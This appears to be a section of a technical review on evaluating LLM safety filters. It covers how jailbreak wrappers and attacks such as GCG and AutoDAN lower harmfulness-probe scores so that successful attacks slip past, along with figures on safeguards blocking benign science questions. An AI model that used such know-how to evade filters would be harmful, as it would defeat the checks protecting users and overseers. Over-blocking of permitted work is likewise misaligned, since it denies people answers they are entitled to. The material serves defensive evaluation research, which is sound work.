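Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's filters for Gemini in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold for their detectors of cyberattack requests by minimizing a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, rather than fixing the false positive rate on benign prompts in advance. False positives in ordinary benign traffic got the heaviest weight. That traffic included user prompts with personal details removed and prompts written for other purposes. The team tested separately on harmless prompts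 that are hard to tell from attacks, which are a serious problem in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers ask similar questions.

Under a weighted rule, the benign false-positive rate depends on how well the score performs. In the running example, moving from the looser to the stricter threshold raises harm recall by 14.8 points and the benign false-positive rate by 5.4. The move is worthwhile if the operator weights a point of benign false positives less than 2.7 times as heavily as a point of missed harm. Two filters tuned this way will usually have different benign false-positive rates, so an evaluator should compare their weighted errors, not just their harm recall.

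More recent figures for Anthropic's models show how much the choice of traffic matters. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic as saying that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, hand a query to another model in under 5% of sessions. If every session had 20 prompts, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean about 0.26% of prompts were flagged.

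On graduate-level science questions the rate was far higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the evaluation company Vals AI let a second model answer whatever Fable 5 refused, the combined score on GPQA Diamond, a standard academic science test, was 93%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 56%, so the safeguards must have stopped at least 37% of the questions. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index by 0.2 points. In a milder case, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did. An operator whose users are chemists should measure the budget on chemists' prompts.

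The harm from a false positive also varies. By default, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 pass a flagged request to another model. Users who turn this off can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's help page. A slightly weaker answer harms a user less than no answer, so an operator with such a fallback can reasonably accept a higher false positive rate.

None of these deployed budgets is close to the settings at which Luo and colleagues found their rising curve. It is still unknown whether a filter at a deployed budget mainly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway.

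### The case for each comparison

An operator choosing a filter for a public service should compare candidates at an equal benign false-positive rate, measured on that service's own traffic. The main drawback of a stricter filter is that it turns away more legitimate users, and blocking an attack that would have failed doesn't affect them. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then compare the share of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts that still succeed. That share is total harm divided by all prompts.

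However, this comparison is a weak test of whether a score predicts harm. A score that carries no information about which attacks succeed will usually beat random blocking, because it can distinguish attacks from ordinary requests. In the running example, the factor is 2.6 for successful attacks but 7.5 for failed ones, so the 2.6 is little evidence that the score predicts harm.

To test whether the score ranks successful attacks above failed ones, a researcher should compare at an equal fraction blocked, among harmful prompts only. This needs no benign prompts or false-positive budget, and it immediately shows if the order is wrong. Matching the fraction blocked also suits a service with limited capacity. If human reviewers can read 6% of all prompts, benign prompts take up places in the queue too, so the operator should match the fraction of all prompts sent to review.

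We learn little from matching on the fraction blocked when a filter catches nearly every attack, because random blocking at that fraction would stop nearly every attack too. Llama Guard is an example. It gives each prompt a yes-or-no verdict, so its AUROC is ½ plus half the difference between the shares it flags in the two groups being compared. Luo and colleagues report an intent AUROC of 0.840 on wrapped prompts, which means the share flagged was 68 percentage points higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones. The outcome AUROC of 0.507 is consistent with Llama Guard flagging all 27 successful attacks and 72 of the 73 failed ones, and their results for Mistral and Qwen are consistent with the same single miss. If so, Llama Guard flagged 99% of the wrapped harmful prompts and 31% of the wrapped benign ones.

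Used as a filter, that verdict would have prevented every harmful answer but blocked almost a third of the benign wrapped prompts. An operator with a 5% budget would need a graded score with an adjustable threshold to use it on such traffic. These rates also differ greatly from those Young found for Llama Guard models with different prompts and a different set-up, so neither set can safely be used to predict the rates on another service.

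Luo and colleagues compared the score they trained on which attacks succeed with the harmfulness score only at an equal fraction blocked, which limits what can be claimed for it. Training a score to separate successful attacks from failed ones does not train it to give benign prompts low scores, so it might block many more legitimate users than the harmfulness score does. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator would set both thresholds to block the same fraction of the same benign prompts and count the harmful answers that remain.

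## Why a harmfulness score can let through the attacks that work

The harmfulness score in the running example was trained to separate harmful requests from benign ones, and its training didn't use any model's answers. It separates them well, but it ranks successful attacks below failed ones. Luo and colleagues designed their experiment to measure both the separation and the ranking on the same prompts.

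This score comes from attention heads, the components of a language model that weight earlier parts of a text when processing a later part. A learned probe, three tokens long, sits in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the user's text. The method measures how strongly 20 selected heads weight the probe at the last position of the input, and a set of decision trees turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The training data were 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails. The probe always sits in the same place, so a wrapper in the user's message cannot change where the measurement is taken.

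The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, each once plain and once inside one of five wrappers. Each wrapper covered 20 harmful and 20 benign requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the harmful prompts without the probe, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

### What wrapping changed

| | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 100 harmful requests | 5 | 27 |
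| Intent AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Average score of harmful prompts minus that of benign prompts | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Outcome AUROC (95% interval) | 0.128 (0.025–0.259) | 0.220 (0.109–0.343) |

Wrapping the harmful requests made them more likely to succeed and also lowered their harmfulness scores. Of the 95 requests that failed in plain form, 23 succeeded when wrapped, and of the five that succeeded in plain form, one failed when wrapped. If wrapping had no effect, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about three times in a million.

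The third row is calculated from two published estimates. Averaged over plain and wrapped prompts, harmful requests scored 0.521 higher than benign ones (95% interval 0.458 to 0.584), and wrapping shrank the gap by 0.257 (0.158 to 0.359). Wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03.

The reversal appeared even without the wrappers. Outcome AUROC was far below 0.5 for the plain prompts, although only five of those prompts succeeded.

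At the 5% setting, the filter blocked 42.5% of the failed wrapped attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. That is still 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would stop if it blocked the same share of benign prompts. The stricter 10% setting blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones, which widened the gap from 27.7 to 51.2 percentage points.

### Where the 23 missed attacks come from

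At the 5% setting, 23 of the 27 successful attacks get through. Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of this leakage to ordinary misses, 23% to the wrappers lowering scores in general, and 24% to the inverse ranking. Readers can reproduce these shares from the fraction of prompts the filter blocks.

The filter misses 45% of plain harmful prompts. If it missed the same share of the 27 successful attacks, about 12 would get through. It misses 65% of wrapped harmful prompts, and at that rate about 17.5 would get through. In fact 23 do, and the difference of about 5.5 comes from the filter ranking successful attacks below failed ones.

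| Source of the missed attacks | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misses | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Wrappers lowering scores in general | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Inverse ranking | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Total | 23 | 19 |

At the looser setting, ordinary misses account for more than half of the leakage, because the filter misses nearly half of harmful prompts even in plain form. Correcting only the ranking would still leave 17 or 18 harmful answers. At the stricter setting, the filter catches most plain harmful prompts, and the inverse ranking accounts for 53% of the remaining leakage.

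These shares are differences between averages, so they do not sort the 23 attacks into three groups. The share for inverse ranking also includes differences between wrappers, which the calculation cannot separate.

### Is the score only telling the wrappers apart?

If one wrapper both worked well and produced low scores, successful attacks would score low overall even if the score could not predict which requests succeed with that wrapper. The wrappers did differ greatly in effectiveness. Three succeeded on only 2 of 20 harmful requests each. The other two must have succeeded on 9 and 12, since no other split fits the published share of success–failure pairs that share a wrapper.

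Luo and colleagues tested this by subtracting each wrapper's average score before ranking the prompts. Outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333, with an interval from 0.236 to 0.444. Differences between wrappers explain some of the reversal, but probably not all of it. In all five groups, the successful attacks had a lower average score than the failed ones, though in one the difference was only 0.03.

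The overall result provides limited evidence about prompts that share a wrapper, because only 303 of the 1,971 pairs compare two such prompts. For the two effective wrappers alone, outcome AUROC was 0.313, with an interval of 0.144 to 0.503, which just includes chance (0.5).

### Other scores and other models

The reversal does not depend on the inserted probe. The table compares that probe with four other scores read from inside the same model, and with Llama Guard 3's classification of the prompt.

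| Score | Intent AUROC, wrapped prompts | Outcome AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned probe | 0.803 | 0.220 (0.109–0.343) |
| Rare tokens in place of the probe | 0.760 | 0.195 (0.101–0.300) |
| Same location, nothing inserted | 0.751 | 0.149 (0.062–0.252) |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.828 | 0.145 (0.061–0.244) |
| Refusal words against agreement words | 0.782 | 0.248 (0.126–0.383) |
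| Llama Guard 3 verdict | 0.840 | 0.507 (0.500–0.521) |

All five internal scores were trained on the same BeaverTails prompts, so they are not independent tests. Luo and colleagues adapted the score for attention to the system prompt from AttentionDefense and the score for refusal words from HiddenDetect, but they changed both detectors enough that the originals might behave differently. Llama Guard's result near 0.5 is weak evidence that text classifiers avoid the problem, because Llama Guard probably flagged 99 of these 100 prompts, which leaves almost nothing to rank.

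The choice of target model matters more. Luo and colleagues computed the score separately from Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and compared each version with each model's answers to the wrapped requests. For Llama's answers, outcome AUROC ranged from 0.172 to 0.292, and for Qwen's from 0.078 to 0.190, with every interval below 0.5. For Mistral's, it ranged from 0.386 to 0.491, and every interval included 0.5. Qwen's results are based on only 10 successes.

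Mistral gave harmful answers to 68 of the plain requests and 70 of the wrapped ones. Fourteen requests succeeded only when wrapped and 12 only when plain, so the wrappers had no clear effect. Luo and colleagues therefore think the Mistral results can't show how the filter handles attacks that succeed because of the wrapper. The results are still useful to someone running Mistral, who should expect this filter to do about as well as random blocking on such prompts, and not clearly worse.

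### Natural prompts and stronger attacks

On the 350 WildJailbreak prompts, which were not built from the five templates, the main score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359. This is about four standard deviations below chance, though closer to 0.5 than the main result. The version of the score with nothing inserted had an outcome AUROC of 0.449, which is consistent with chance.

Luo and colleagues also ran seven published attacks on Llama. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and AutoDAN searches for whole prompts. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly, and AutoDAN-Turbo also stores strategies that worked. Many-shot fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and Best-of-N tries many variants.

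| Attack | Success rate, Llama Guard 3 | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | Success rate, Qwen3 | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17% | 0.189 (0.085–0.315) | 9% | 0.264 (0.089–0.476) |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 0.195 (0.110–0.291) | 20% | 0.237 (0.131–0.360) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% | 0.284 (0.143–0.447) | 14% | 0.515 (0.262–0.767) |
| TAP | 16% | 0.310 (0.140–0.500) | 6% | 0.206 (0.043–0.426) |
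| Best-of-N | 94% | 0.345 (0.167–0.541) | 26% | 0.536 (0.444–0.626) |
| Many-shot | 18% | 0.478 (0.380–0.576) | 18% | 0.494 (0.395–0.591) |
| PAIR | 52% | 0.485 (0.371–0.599) | 7% | 0.425 (0.237–0.624) |

The reversal is clear under both judges for GCG and AutoDAN, and Many-shot shows no sign of it. The results for the other attacks depend on the judge or are too imprecise to show whether the reversal occurs. TAP's low figure under Qwen3 comes from just three successes in 50 attempts. None of the 14 intervals lies above 0.5, so no attack gives good evidence that the score ranks successes correctly.

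These rows and the nine combinations of scores and target models make 23 results, but all of them come from the same 200 requests, so they are not separate replications. Luo and colleagues estimate that the 23 results provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Pooling them with allowance for this overlap gives an outcome AUROC of 0.313, with an interval from 0.212 to 0.422.

They also report that 92% of the successful attacks in this set passed the 5% threshold. That figure alone does not show a reversal, because a filter that rarely blocked anything would let through just as many.

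While checking these results, the researchers found that a software bug had attached some scores and answers to the wrong prompts for five of the seven attacks. They regenerated the affected records. Six of the 14 intervals were entirely below 0.5 both before and after the fix, though they were not exactly the same six.

### How much depends on the judge

Several of the attack searches used Llama Guard to decide which attempts to keep, so Llama Guard is not an independent judge. The GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP searches did not use Qwen3, so its labels are an important check on those attacks. In the running example, the outcome AUROC is 0.220 under both judges, although Qwen3 labels only about half as many attempts as successful.

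Gao (2026) found a similar difference between types of judge in a set of 596 answers that people had labelled. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not harmful according to the human majority. Three general chat models caught only 6 to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81 to 94% of the answers they flagged were harmful. If Llama Guard and Qwen3 differ in the same way, with one flagging too many answers and the other too few, it is reassuring that the main reversal appears under both. They could still share an error, such as overlooking harm in answers with a particular style, and only human labels could rule that out.

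### The proposed mechanism

Luo and colleagues suggest that a wrapper may weaken the features that the harmfulness score depends on and separately change the processes that determine whether the model complies. The score would then fall while the chance of a harmful answer rose, without either change causing the other. They call this a hypothesis because their experiment does not identify a single causal route: they compared scores with outcomes but did not alter the internal features to see whether compliance followed.

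Diluted attention is a more mundane explanation, but it could account for only part of the effect at most. A head's attention weights over the input add up to one, so a longer prompt leaves less attention for the system prompt, which contains the probe. Wrapping reduced the system prompt's share from 0.383 to 0.225. When the researchers divided the probe's weight by this share and retrained the score, the outcome AUROC was 0.351, still below chance.

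Two results fit poorly with the idea that successful attacks are simply the ones whose features the wrapper weakened most. First, the reversal also appears in plain prompts, which have no wrapper. Second, among the requests that failed in plain form, the change in score from plain to wrapped hardly predicts which ones succeed once wrapped. Ranking by that change gives an AUROC of 0.421, about one standard deviation from chance, while ranking by the wrapped score gives 0.254.

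A simpler explanation would be that the model refuses prompts in which it detects harm, so those it answers tend to have weaker signs of harm. A score based on the same signs will rank those prompts low, with or without a wrapper. This would also fit Mistral, which refused too few plain requests to filter out the ones with stronger signs of harm. Luo and colleagues do not test this explanation against their own.

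Earlier work supports the claim that attacks weaken internal signs of harm, but not that more weakening makes an attack more successful. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared four chat models' activations on harmful requests with and without various jailbreaks. They defined a "harmfulness" direction as the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless questions, then measured how closely each prompt's activations matched it. Effective jailbreaks reduced the match in most models. However, the types that reduced it most did not have the highest success rates, and one type succeeded on 97% of requests to a Qwen model despite reducing the match comparatively little. They also describe their evidence as correlational.

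A harmfulness score computed from a model's activations may measure different things depending on where in the prompt the activations are taken. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations at the end of the user's instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole input, after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of whether a request could cause harm. Shifting them along the refusal direction mostly made the model refuse without changing that judgment.

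In the running example, the learned probe's score uses attention from the final input position, and the two scores adapted from published detectors are also computed from that position. A score trained to detect harmful requests could have partly learned to detect an upcoming refusal. Successful attacks would then tend to score low, because the model does not refuse them. This is only a possibility, since Zhao and colleagues studied activations rather than attention weights, but the agreement among the internal scores does not rule it out.

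Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction. Among attacks that had succeeded against Llama-3-8B, it detected all of those that used prompt templates and 65% of those that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 detected 50% and 6.8%, respectively. A harmfulness score can therefore catch many successful attacks, although on Qwen2-7B Latent Guard detected only 53.5% of the successful template attacks. The results do not give Latent Guard's outcome AUROC, which would also require scores for failed attacks.

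Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, likewise found that some attention heads lose their safety signal during a successful attack while others keep it or respond more strongly. Because their sample contained only requests that the model refused in plain form and answered under attack, it can't show whether the surviving signals are stronger in successful or failed attacks. That comparison is needed to tell whether a filter that reads these signals would avoid the reversal.

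*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) provides more direct evidence about cause. Under PAIR attacks, safety features lost activation only when the suppression acting on them rose, and increasing that suppression was enough to turn refusals into answers. This suggests that the weakened features and compliance are more closely linked than two separate changes would be. Restoring any single feature rarely brought the refusal back, which suggests that many features act together. But Luo and colleagues found no clear reversal for some attacks, including PAIR, so a feature can lose activation under an attack without predicting which attempts will succeed.

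The results for individual heads don't settle the question either. Across Llama's 1,024 heads, the better a head separated harmful from benign requests, the worse it tended to rank outcomes (correlation −0.85). But Luo and colleagues still got an average correlation of −0.71 when they simulated outcomes that depended only on the overall score, with no specialized heads.

By early October 2026, no one appeared to have published a replication or rebuttal of their result. The closest evidence comes from these related studies, which used different prompts and mostly different models.

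### Training the score on outcomes instead

The same internal measurements can predict whether an attack will succeed if the training labels record success. Luo and colleagues trained a second score to separate successful attacks from failed ones and tested it only on requests left out of its training. Its outcome AUROC on the wrapped harmful prompts was 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harmfulness score. This second score lowered the admitted harm rate to 0.062 with 35 prompts blocked.

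The new score captured more than which wrappers work. A baseline that used each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower. When the researchers left one wrapper out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was still 0.875, with an interval from 0.800 to 0.939. Shuffling the success labels before training lowered the AUROC to about 0.50, as expected if the original result reflects real information.

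The method performed worse on natural prompts. On WildJailbreak, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a simple model that used only the words in the prompt. The estimated advantage from the internal measurements was 0.077, but the interval is wide, from 0.016 to 0.139.

This result also depends on the judge. With Qwen3's labels, the AUROC on wrapped prompts fell to 0.883, and the 14 successes were too few to tell whether the score reflected anything beyond each wrapper's success rate. Only Llama Guard's labels support the claim that the score can pick out the successful requests within a wrapper.

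A new kind of attack is a harder test than a new template. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. On methods the probes had seen in training, they were over 80% accurate for Llama-3.1-8B, the target model in the running example.

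The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Accuracy on the missing method was often worse than random guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. The Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training, was an exception. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, though they say other kinds of probe might find a common one. The 0.875 for an unseen wrapper is therefore a poor guide to performance on GCG or Many-shot. All five wrappers are fixed texts placed around a request, and an attacker can use something else.

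A prompt's context may also affect whether an attack succeeds. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) trained a probe on activations from just before the model began its answer, and the probe separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. The study then kept the attack the same and varied only surrounding context that was irrelevant to safety. Success rates changed, and were higher in the contexts that the probe associated with success. A filter trained on attack outcomes would miss this variation if it scored the prompt alone.

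An outcome-trained score is also specific to its target model. Luo and colleagues sampled five answers per request from Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and counted a request as successful if any of the five was harmful. The outcome differed among the three models for 81% of the requests, compared with 29% expected if the choice of model made no difference. An operator who replaces the model would need new outcome labels to check the score and probably to retrain it. Collecting them means letting the new model answer harmful prompts, including those the filter would normally block.

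## Estimating the curves when blocked prompts have no outcome

Live logs contain no answers to blocked prompts, so an operator running the example filter could not tell from the logs that 4 of the 35 blocked prompts would have led to harm.

Courts have the same difficulty with bail. A defendant detained before trial cannot reoffend or miss a court date, so courts observe these outcomes only for defendants the judge released. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Selective Labels Problem* that the released defendants are not a random sample, which makes it hard to evaluate a model that would have released different people.

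Their method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The evaluator takes the defendants released by the most lenient judges and uses the model to choose more of them to detain, until the detention rate matches that of a stricter judge. Filter logs can likewise be used only to evaluate stricter filtering. An operator who blocks 35 prompts can calculate exactly what blocking 50 would have done, because the other 15 got answers, but can't calculate what blocking 20 would have done.

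Filters with a fixed threshold are easier to study than judges in one respect, because they decide on the score alone and the operator can record every score. A defendant's behaviour in court might affect both a judge's decision and the outcome without appearing in the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases like this.

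### Bounds from live logs

Suppose an operator knows only that the filter blocked 35 prompts and that 23 of the 65 admitted prompts led to harmful answers. The base harm rate could be as low as 23/100, if none of the blocked prompts would have led to harm, or as high as 58/100, if all of them would have. With c harmful answers among the admitted prompts and n of N prompts blocked,

c/N ≤ base harm rate ≤ (c + n)/N.

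The width of this range equals the fraction of prompts blocked. The admitted harm rate of 35.4% lies inside the range, so the operator cannot tell whether the filter raised or lowered the harm rate. The filter raised it if 12 or fewer of the blocked prompts would have led to harm, and lowered it if 13 or more would have. Harm recall could be anywhere from 0 to 35/58 (60%).

The same method gives a range for each looser threshold:

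| Prompts blocked | Harmful answers, from live logs | Admitted harm rate, from live logs | Actual admitted harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23–58 | 0.230–0.580 | 0.270 |
| 10 | 23–48 | 0.256–0.533 | 0.289 |
| 20 | 23–38 | 0.288–0.475 | 0.300 |
| 30 | 23–28 | 0.329–0.400 | 0.329 |
| 35 | 23 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| 40 | 23 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 50 | 21 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

Assuming that blocked prompts are at least as dangerous as admitted ones narrows the range, but it can exclude the true base rate. An operator might assume this because the filter picked the blocked prompts for looking harmful. The base rate would then have to be at least 35.4%, and the filter could not have raised the rate of harm among admitted prompts above it. In the running example the assumption is false, and the true base rate is 27%.

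The bounds are even less informative when harm is rare. In the earlier stream of 10,000 prompts, 1% of them harmful, the filter blocked 599 prompts and 23 harmful answers got through. The admitted harm rate is 0.245%, but the base rate could be from 0.23% to 6.2%. The filter lowered the harm rate if at least two of the blocked prompts would have led to harm, and raised it otherwise.

Replacing a filter raises the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve. Suppose a new filter also blocks 35 prompts, only 15 of which the old filter blocked. It would stop, say, 12 of the 23 harmful answers in the logs and admit 20 prompts that never got an answer. The new filter would then allow between 11 and 31 harmful answers, so the operator couldn't tell whether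 it was better than the old one.

### Getting outcomes for blocked prompts

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study what can be learned about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness when some outcomes are missing. If nothing is known about how the cases with outcomes were selected, they obtain a range of possible values, following the economist Charles Manski's approach. To get a single value, they assume that cases with the same recorded features have similar outcomes whether or not those outcomes are observed, and that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

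A filter satisfies the assumption about similar cases because it treats prompts with the same score alike. But prompts above a fixed threshold never get an answer, and no statistical adjustment can correct for that, so the operator has to get answers to at least some of the blocked prompts.

For a test set, the evaluator can generate an answer to every prompt before applying any filter, as Luo and colleagues did. Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored one answer for each of their 970 prompts. They had Jev score all 774 answers that were not refusals, although the tiered filter they reported needed only 79 of those scores. The extra scores let them reconstruct the filter's results at every combination of thresholds without running the model again.

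This gives complete outcomes for the test set, but the test prompts may differ from what users send. On live traffic, the operator can send a random sample of the blocked prompts to an isolated copy of the model, whose answers go only to the judge. If the model can use tools, the copy needs simulated ones. A court can't do this with detained defendants, because it can only learn what they would have done by releasing some of them.

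A modest sample can narrow the range a lot. Suppose the operator receives 10,000 prompts in the same proportions as the running example and blocks 3,500, of which 400 would have led to harm. Without sampling, the base rate could be anywhere from 23% to 58%. A random sample of 200 blocked prompts would contain about 23 that would have led to harm, and the estimated base rate would be 27%, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points.

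Rare harms need larger samples. Of the 599 prompts blocked in the 1% stream, 4 would have led to harm, and a random sample of 200 would miss all four about one time in five. Answering all 599 would avoid that risk. An operator who can't do that could sample more heavily where harm seems more likely and weight each sampled prompt by one over its chance of selection.

The isolated copy should use the same model version, system prompt and decoding as the live service. Even then, its answers may differ from the live service's. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 prompts under greedy decoding and got a different answer for 6.3% of them. The differences arose when two candidate words were nearly tied and the way the computer grouped the prompts determined which was chosen. Luo and colleagues also drew five random answers per prompt, and the outcome AUROC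 for single draws ranged from 0.175 to 0.257, so their main finding did not depend on any one draw.

If operators train a new score on their logs, the missing outcomes also distort the score itself. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates a narrower quantity than intended. For a filter, it would estimate how likely a prompt is to cause harm given that the old filter admitted it. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an example in which a threshold hides 90% of cases, and retraining on the visible 10% gives a model as far from the correct one as any allowed model can be.

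### Which prompts the denominator includes

Published evaluations also have prompts without outcomes, and their rates depend on whether the researchers counted those prompts. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tested AI agents that handle emergency reports and can dispatch responders or send public alerts. It calculated each rate only over the episodes in which the model ran. For GPT-5, this excluded 11 to 15 attacks in each condition, which the cloud provider's content filter rejected before they reached the model.

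GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 0% in every condition, but Yusuf and colleagues warn that this is based on as few as 12 executed episodes. They calculate intervals by resampling, which can't show the uncertainty here because resampling 12 failures always gives 12 failures. An exact 95% interval for 0 successes in 12 attempts runs from 0 to 26%. The provider's filter blocked the other 15 attacks, so the success rate against the whole system was 0 in 27. Without the filter, the model's success rate on the same 27 attacks could have been anywhere from 0 to 15/27 (56%).

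The missing episodes can also mislead a reader who compares defences. The published percentages imply that GPT-5 contained (the researchers' term for handling an attack correctly) 13 of 16 attacks with no added defence and 11 of 12 with the researchers' own. The containment rate rose from 81% to 92%, although the number of contained attacks fell by two. The provider's filter had rejected four more attacks when the defence was added. The filter also blocked one genuine emergency in each condition. Counting it as a failure raises the share of emergencies the system failed to act on from 5 in 8 to 6 in 9 without the added defence, and from 3 in 8 to 4 in 9 with it.

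A rate can also depend on which sources of prompts it combines. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took their 720 harmful prompts from two collections, AdvBench and the unsafe part of XSTest:

| | Answered without a filter | Blocked | Admitted | Answered with the filter | Share of admitted prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 349 of 520 (67.1%) | 517 | 3 | 2 | 66.7% |
| XSTest, unsafe | 178 of 200 (89.0%) | 181 | 19 | 15 | 78.9% |
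| Both | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 698 | 22 | 17 | 77.3% |

The combined rate rises from 73.2% to 77.3%, although it falls within each collection. The filter blocked nearly all the AdvBench prompts, so they made up 72% of the harmful prompts submitted but 14% of those admitted. Most of the admitted prompts came from XSTest, whose prompts the model answered more often. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in every group reverses when the groups are combined. If the filter had admitted as many prompts from each collection as it did, but chosen them at random, the model would have answered about 19 of the 22 instead of 17.

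None of these differences is statistically clear, since the 95% interval for 17 out of 22 is 57% to 90%. If we include the 250 benign prompts and assume none of them led to harm, the rate falls from 54% (527/970) without a filter to 7% (17/248) among admitted prompts.

Another common measure doesn't account for whether the attack worked. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the share of harmful requests for which a filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 57% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2-7B. Only 17% of all AutoDAN attacks on that model succeeded without a filter, so most of the attacks that passed must have failed. Total harm could have been anywhere from 0 to 17%, because the two percentages don't show how many of the successful attacks passed.

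On Mistral-7B, the same attack succeeded in 98% of attempts, and 37% of attempts passed the filter. At least 35% must therefore have done both, so total harm was between 35% and 37%. A reader can calculate total harm exactly in every case only if the researchers report how many attempts both passed and succeeded.

### Errors in the harm labels

Suppose the judge labels a share v of the truly harmful answers as harmful, and wrongly labels a share w of the harmless ones. If v and w are the same at every score, a true admitted harm rate of R appears as

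measured rate = w + (v − w) × R.

Every difference between points on the curve shrinks to v − w times its true size. With v = 0.80 and w = 0.05, a true rise from 27.0% to 35.4% would appear as a rise from 25.3% to 31.5%, or 6.3 points instead of 8.4. The curve is flatter but still rises, and the outcome AUROC moves towards 0.5. An evaluator who knows v and w can reverse the formula to recover R.

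In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, these errors can be large on difficult answers. One of the two researchers labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated labels. Most were answers that the automated grader had refused to judge or judged inconsistently. The automated labels were "harmful" for 69% of the answers the researcher judged harmful and 48% of those the researcher judged harmless. On answers like these, a curve would lose about four fifths of its slope. But the sample was chosen for difficulty, and using the human labels in the full results raised attack success by at most 6 points for any safeguard.

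The judge's errors distort the estimate more when they depend on the filter's score. A judge and a filter that rely on similar signs of harm may both miss the same disguised attacks. In the running example, suppose 27 answers are truly harmful, and the judge detects all 4 from blocked prompts but misses 10 of the 23 from admitted ones. Filtering would then raise the measured rate from 17% to 20%, which is less than half the true increase. If the judge missed 16 of the 23, the measured rate would be 11% both before and after filtering.

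The opposite error can create a rise where there is none. If a judge too often labels answers to innocent-looking prompts as harmful, most of the false labels will be on admitted prompts. Luo and colleagues got the same outcome AUROC with a second judge, which is some reassurance against either error. A more direct check is to have people label random samples of answers to high-scoring and low-scoring prompts, then compare the judge's error rates on the two groups.

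Judges can also decline to give a label. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model, and used another language model to judge its answers. The judge declined to label 240 of 8,003 answers. Of these, 197 came from the most successful attack, and a second judge from another developer labelled 152 of those harmful. The answers the first judge left unlabelled were about as long as the ones it labelled, and Vicuna had not refused in any of them.

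Counting the grader's refusals as safe outcomes would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected defence. With no safeguard, the most successful attack produced a harmful answer in 74% of 300 attempts, according to the combined labels. Counting all 28 ungraded answers as safe would have given 66%, and counting them all as harmful, 75%.

The strongest safeguard, a classifier that checks both prompts and answers, reduced the rate to 3%. It had no ungraded answers because it blocked almost everything before grading. Counting the grader's refusals as safe would therefore also have understated the classifier's benefit, giving 63 percentage points instead of 71. Evaluators should report ungraded answers separately and give the range of rates possible, as they should for blocked prompts.

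A grader that doesn't refuse to judge an answer can still be inconsistent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same grader the same answer twice, the harm label changed in 4.7% of cases, so they had it judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority label.

### Intervals for the running example

Even with every outcome known and correctly labelled, 100 prompts leave a lot of uncertainty about prompts in general. The first four intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small counts. The last interval accounts for the 65 admitted prompts being a subset of the 100.

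| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base harm rate | 27/100 = 27% | 19% to 36% |
| Admitted harm rate | 23/65 = 35% | 25% to 48% |
| Total harm divided by all prompts | 23/100 = 23% | 16% to 32% |
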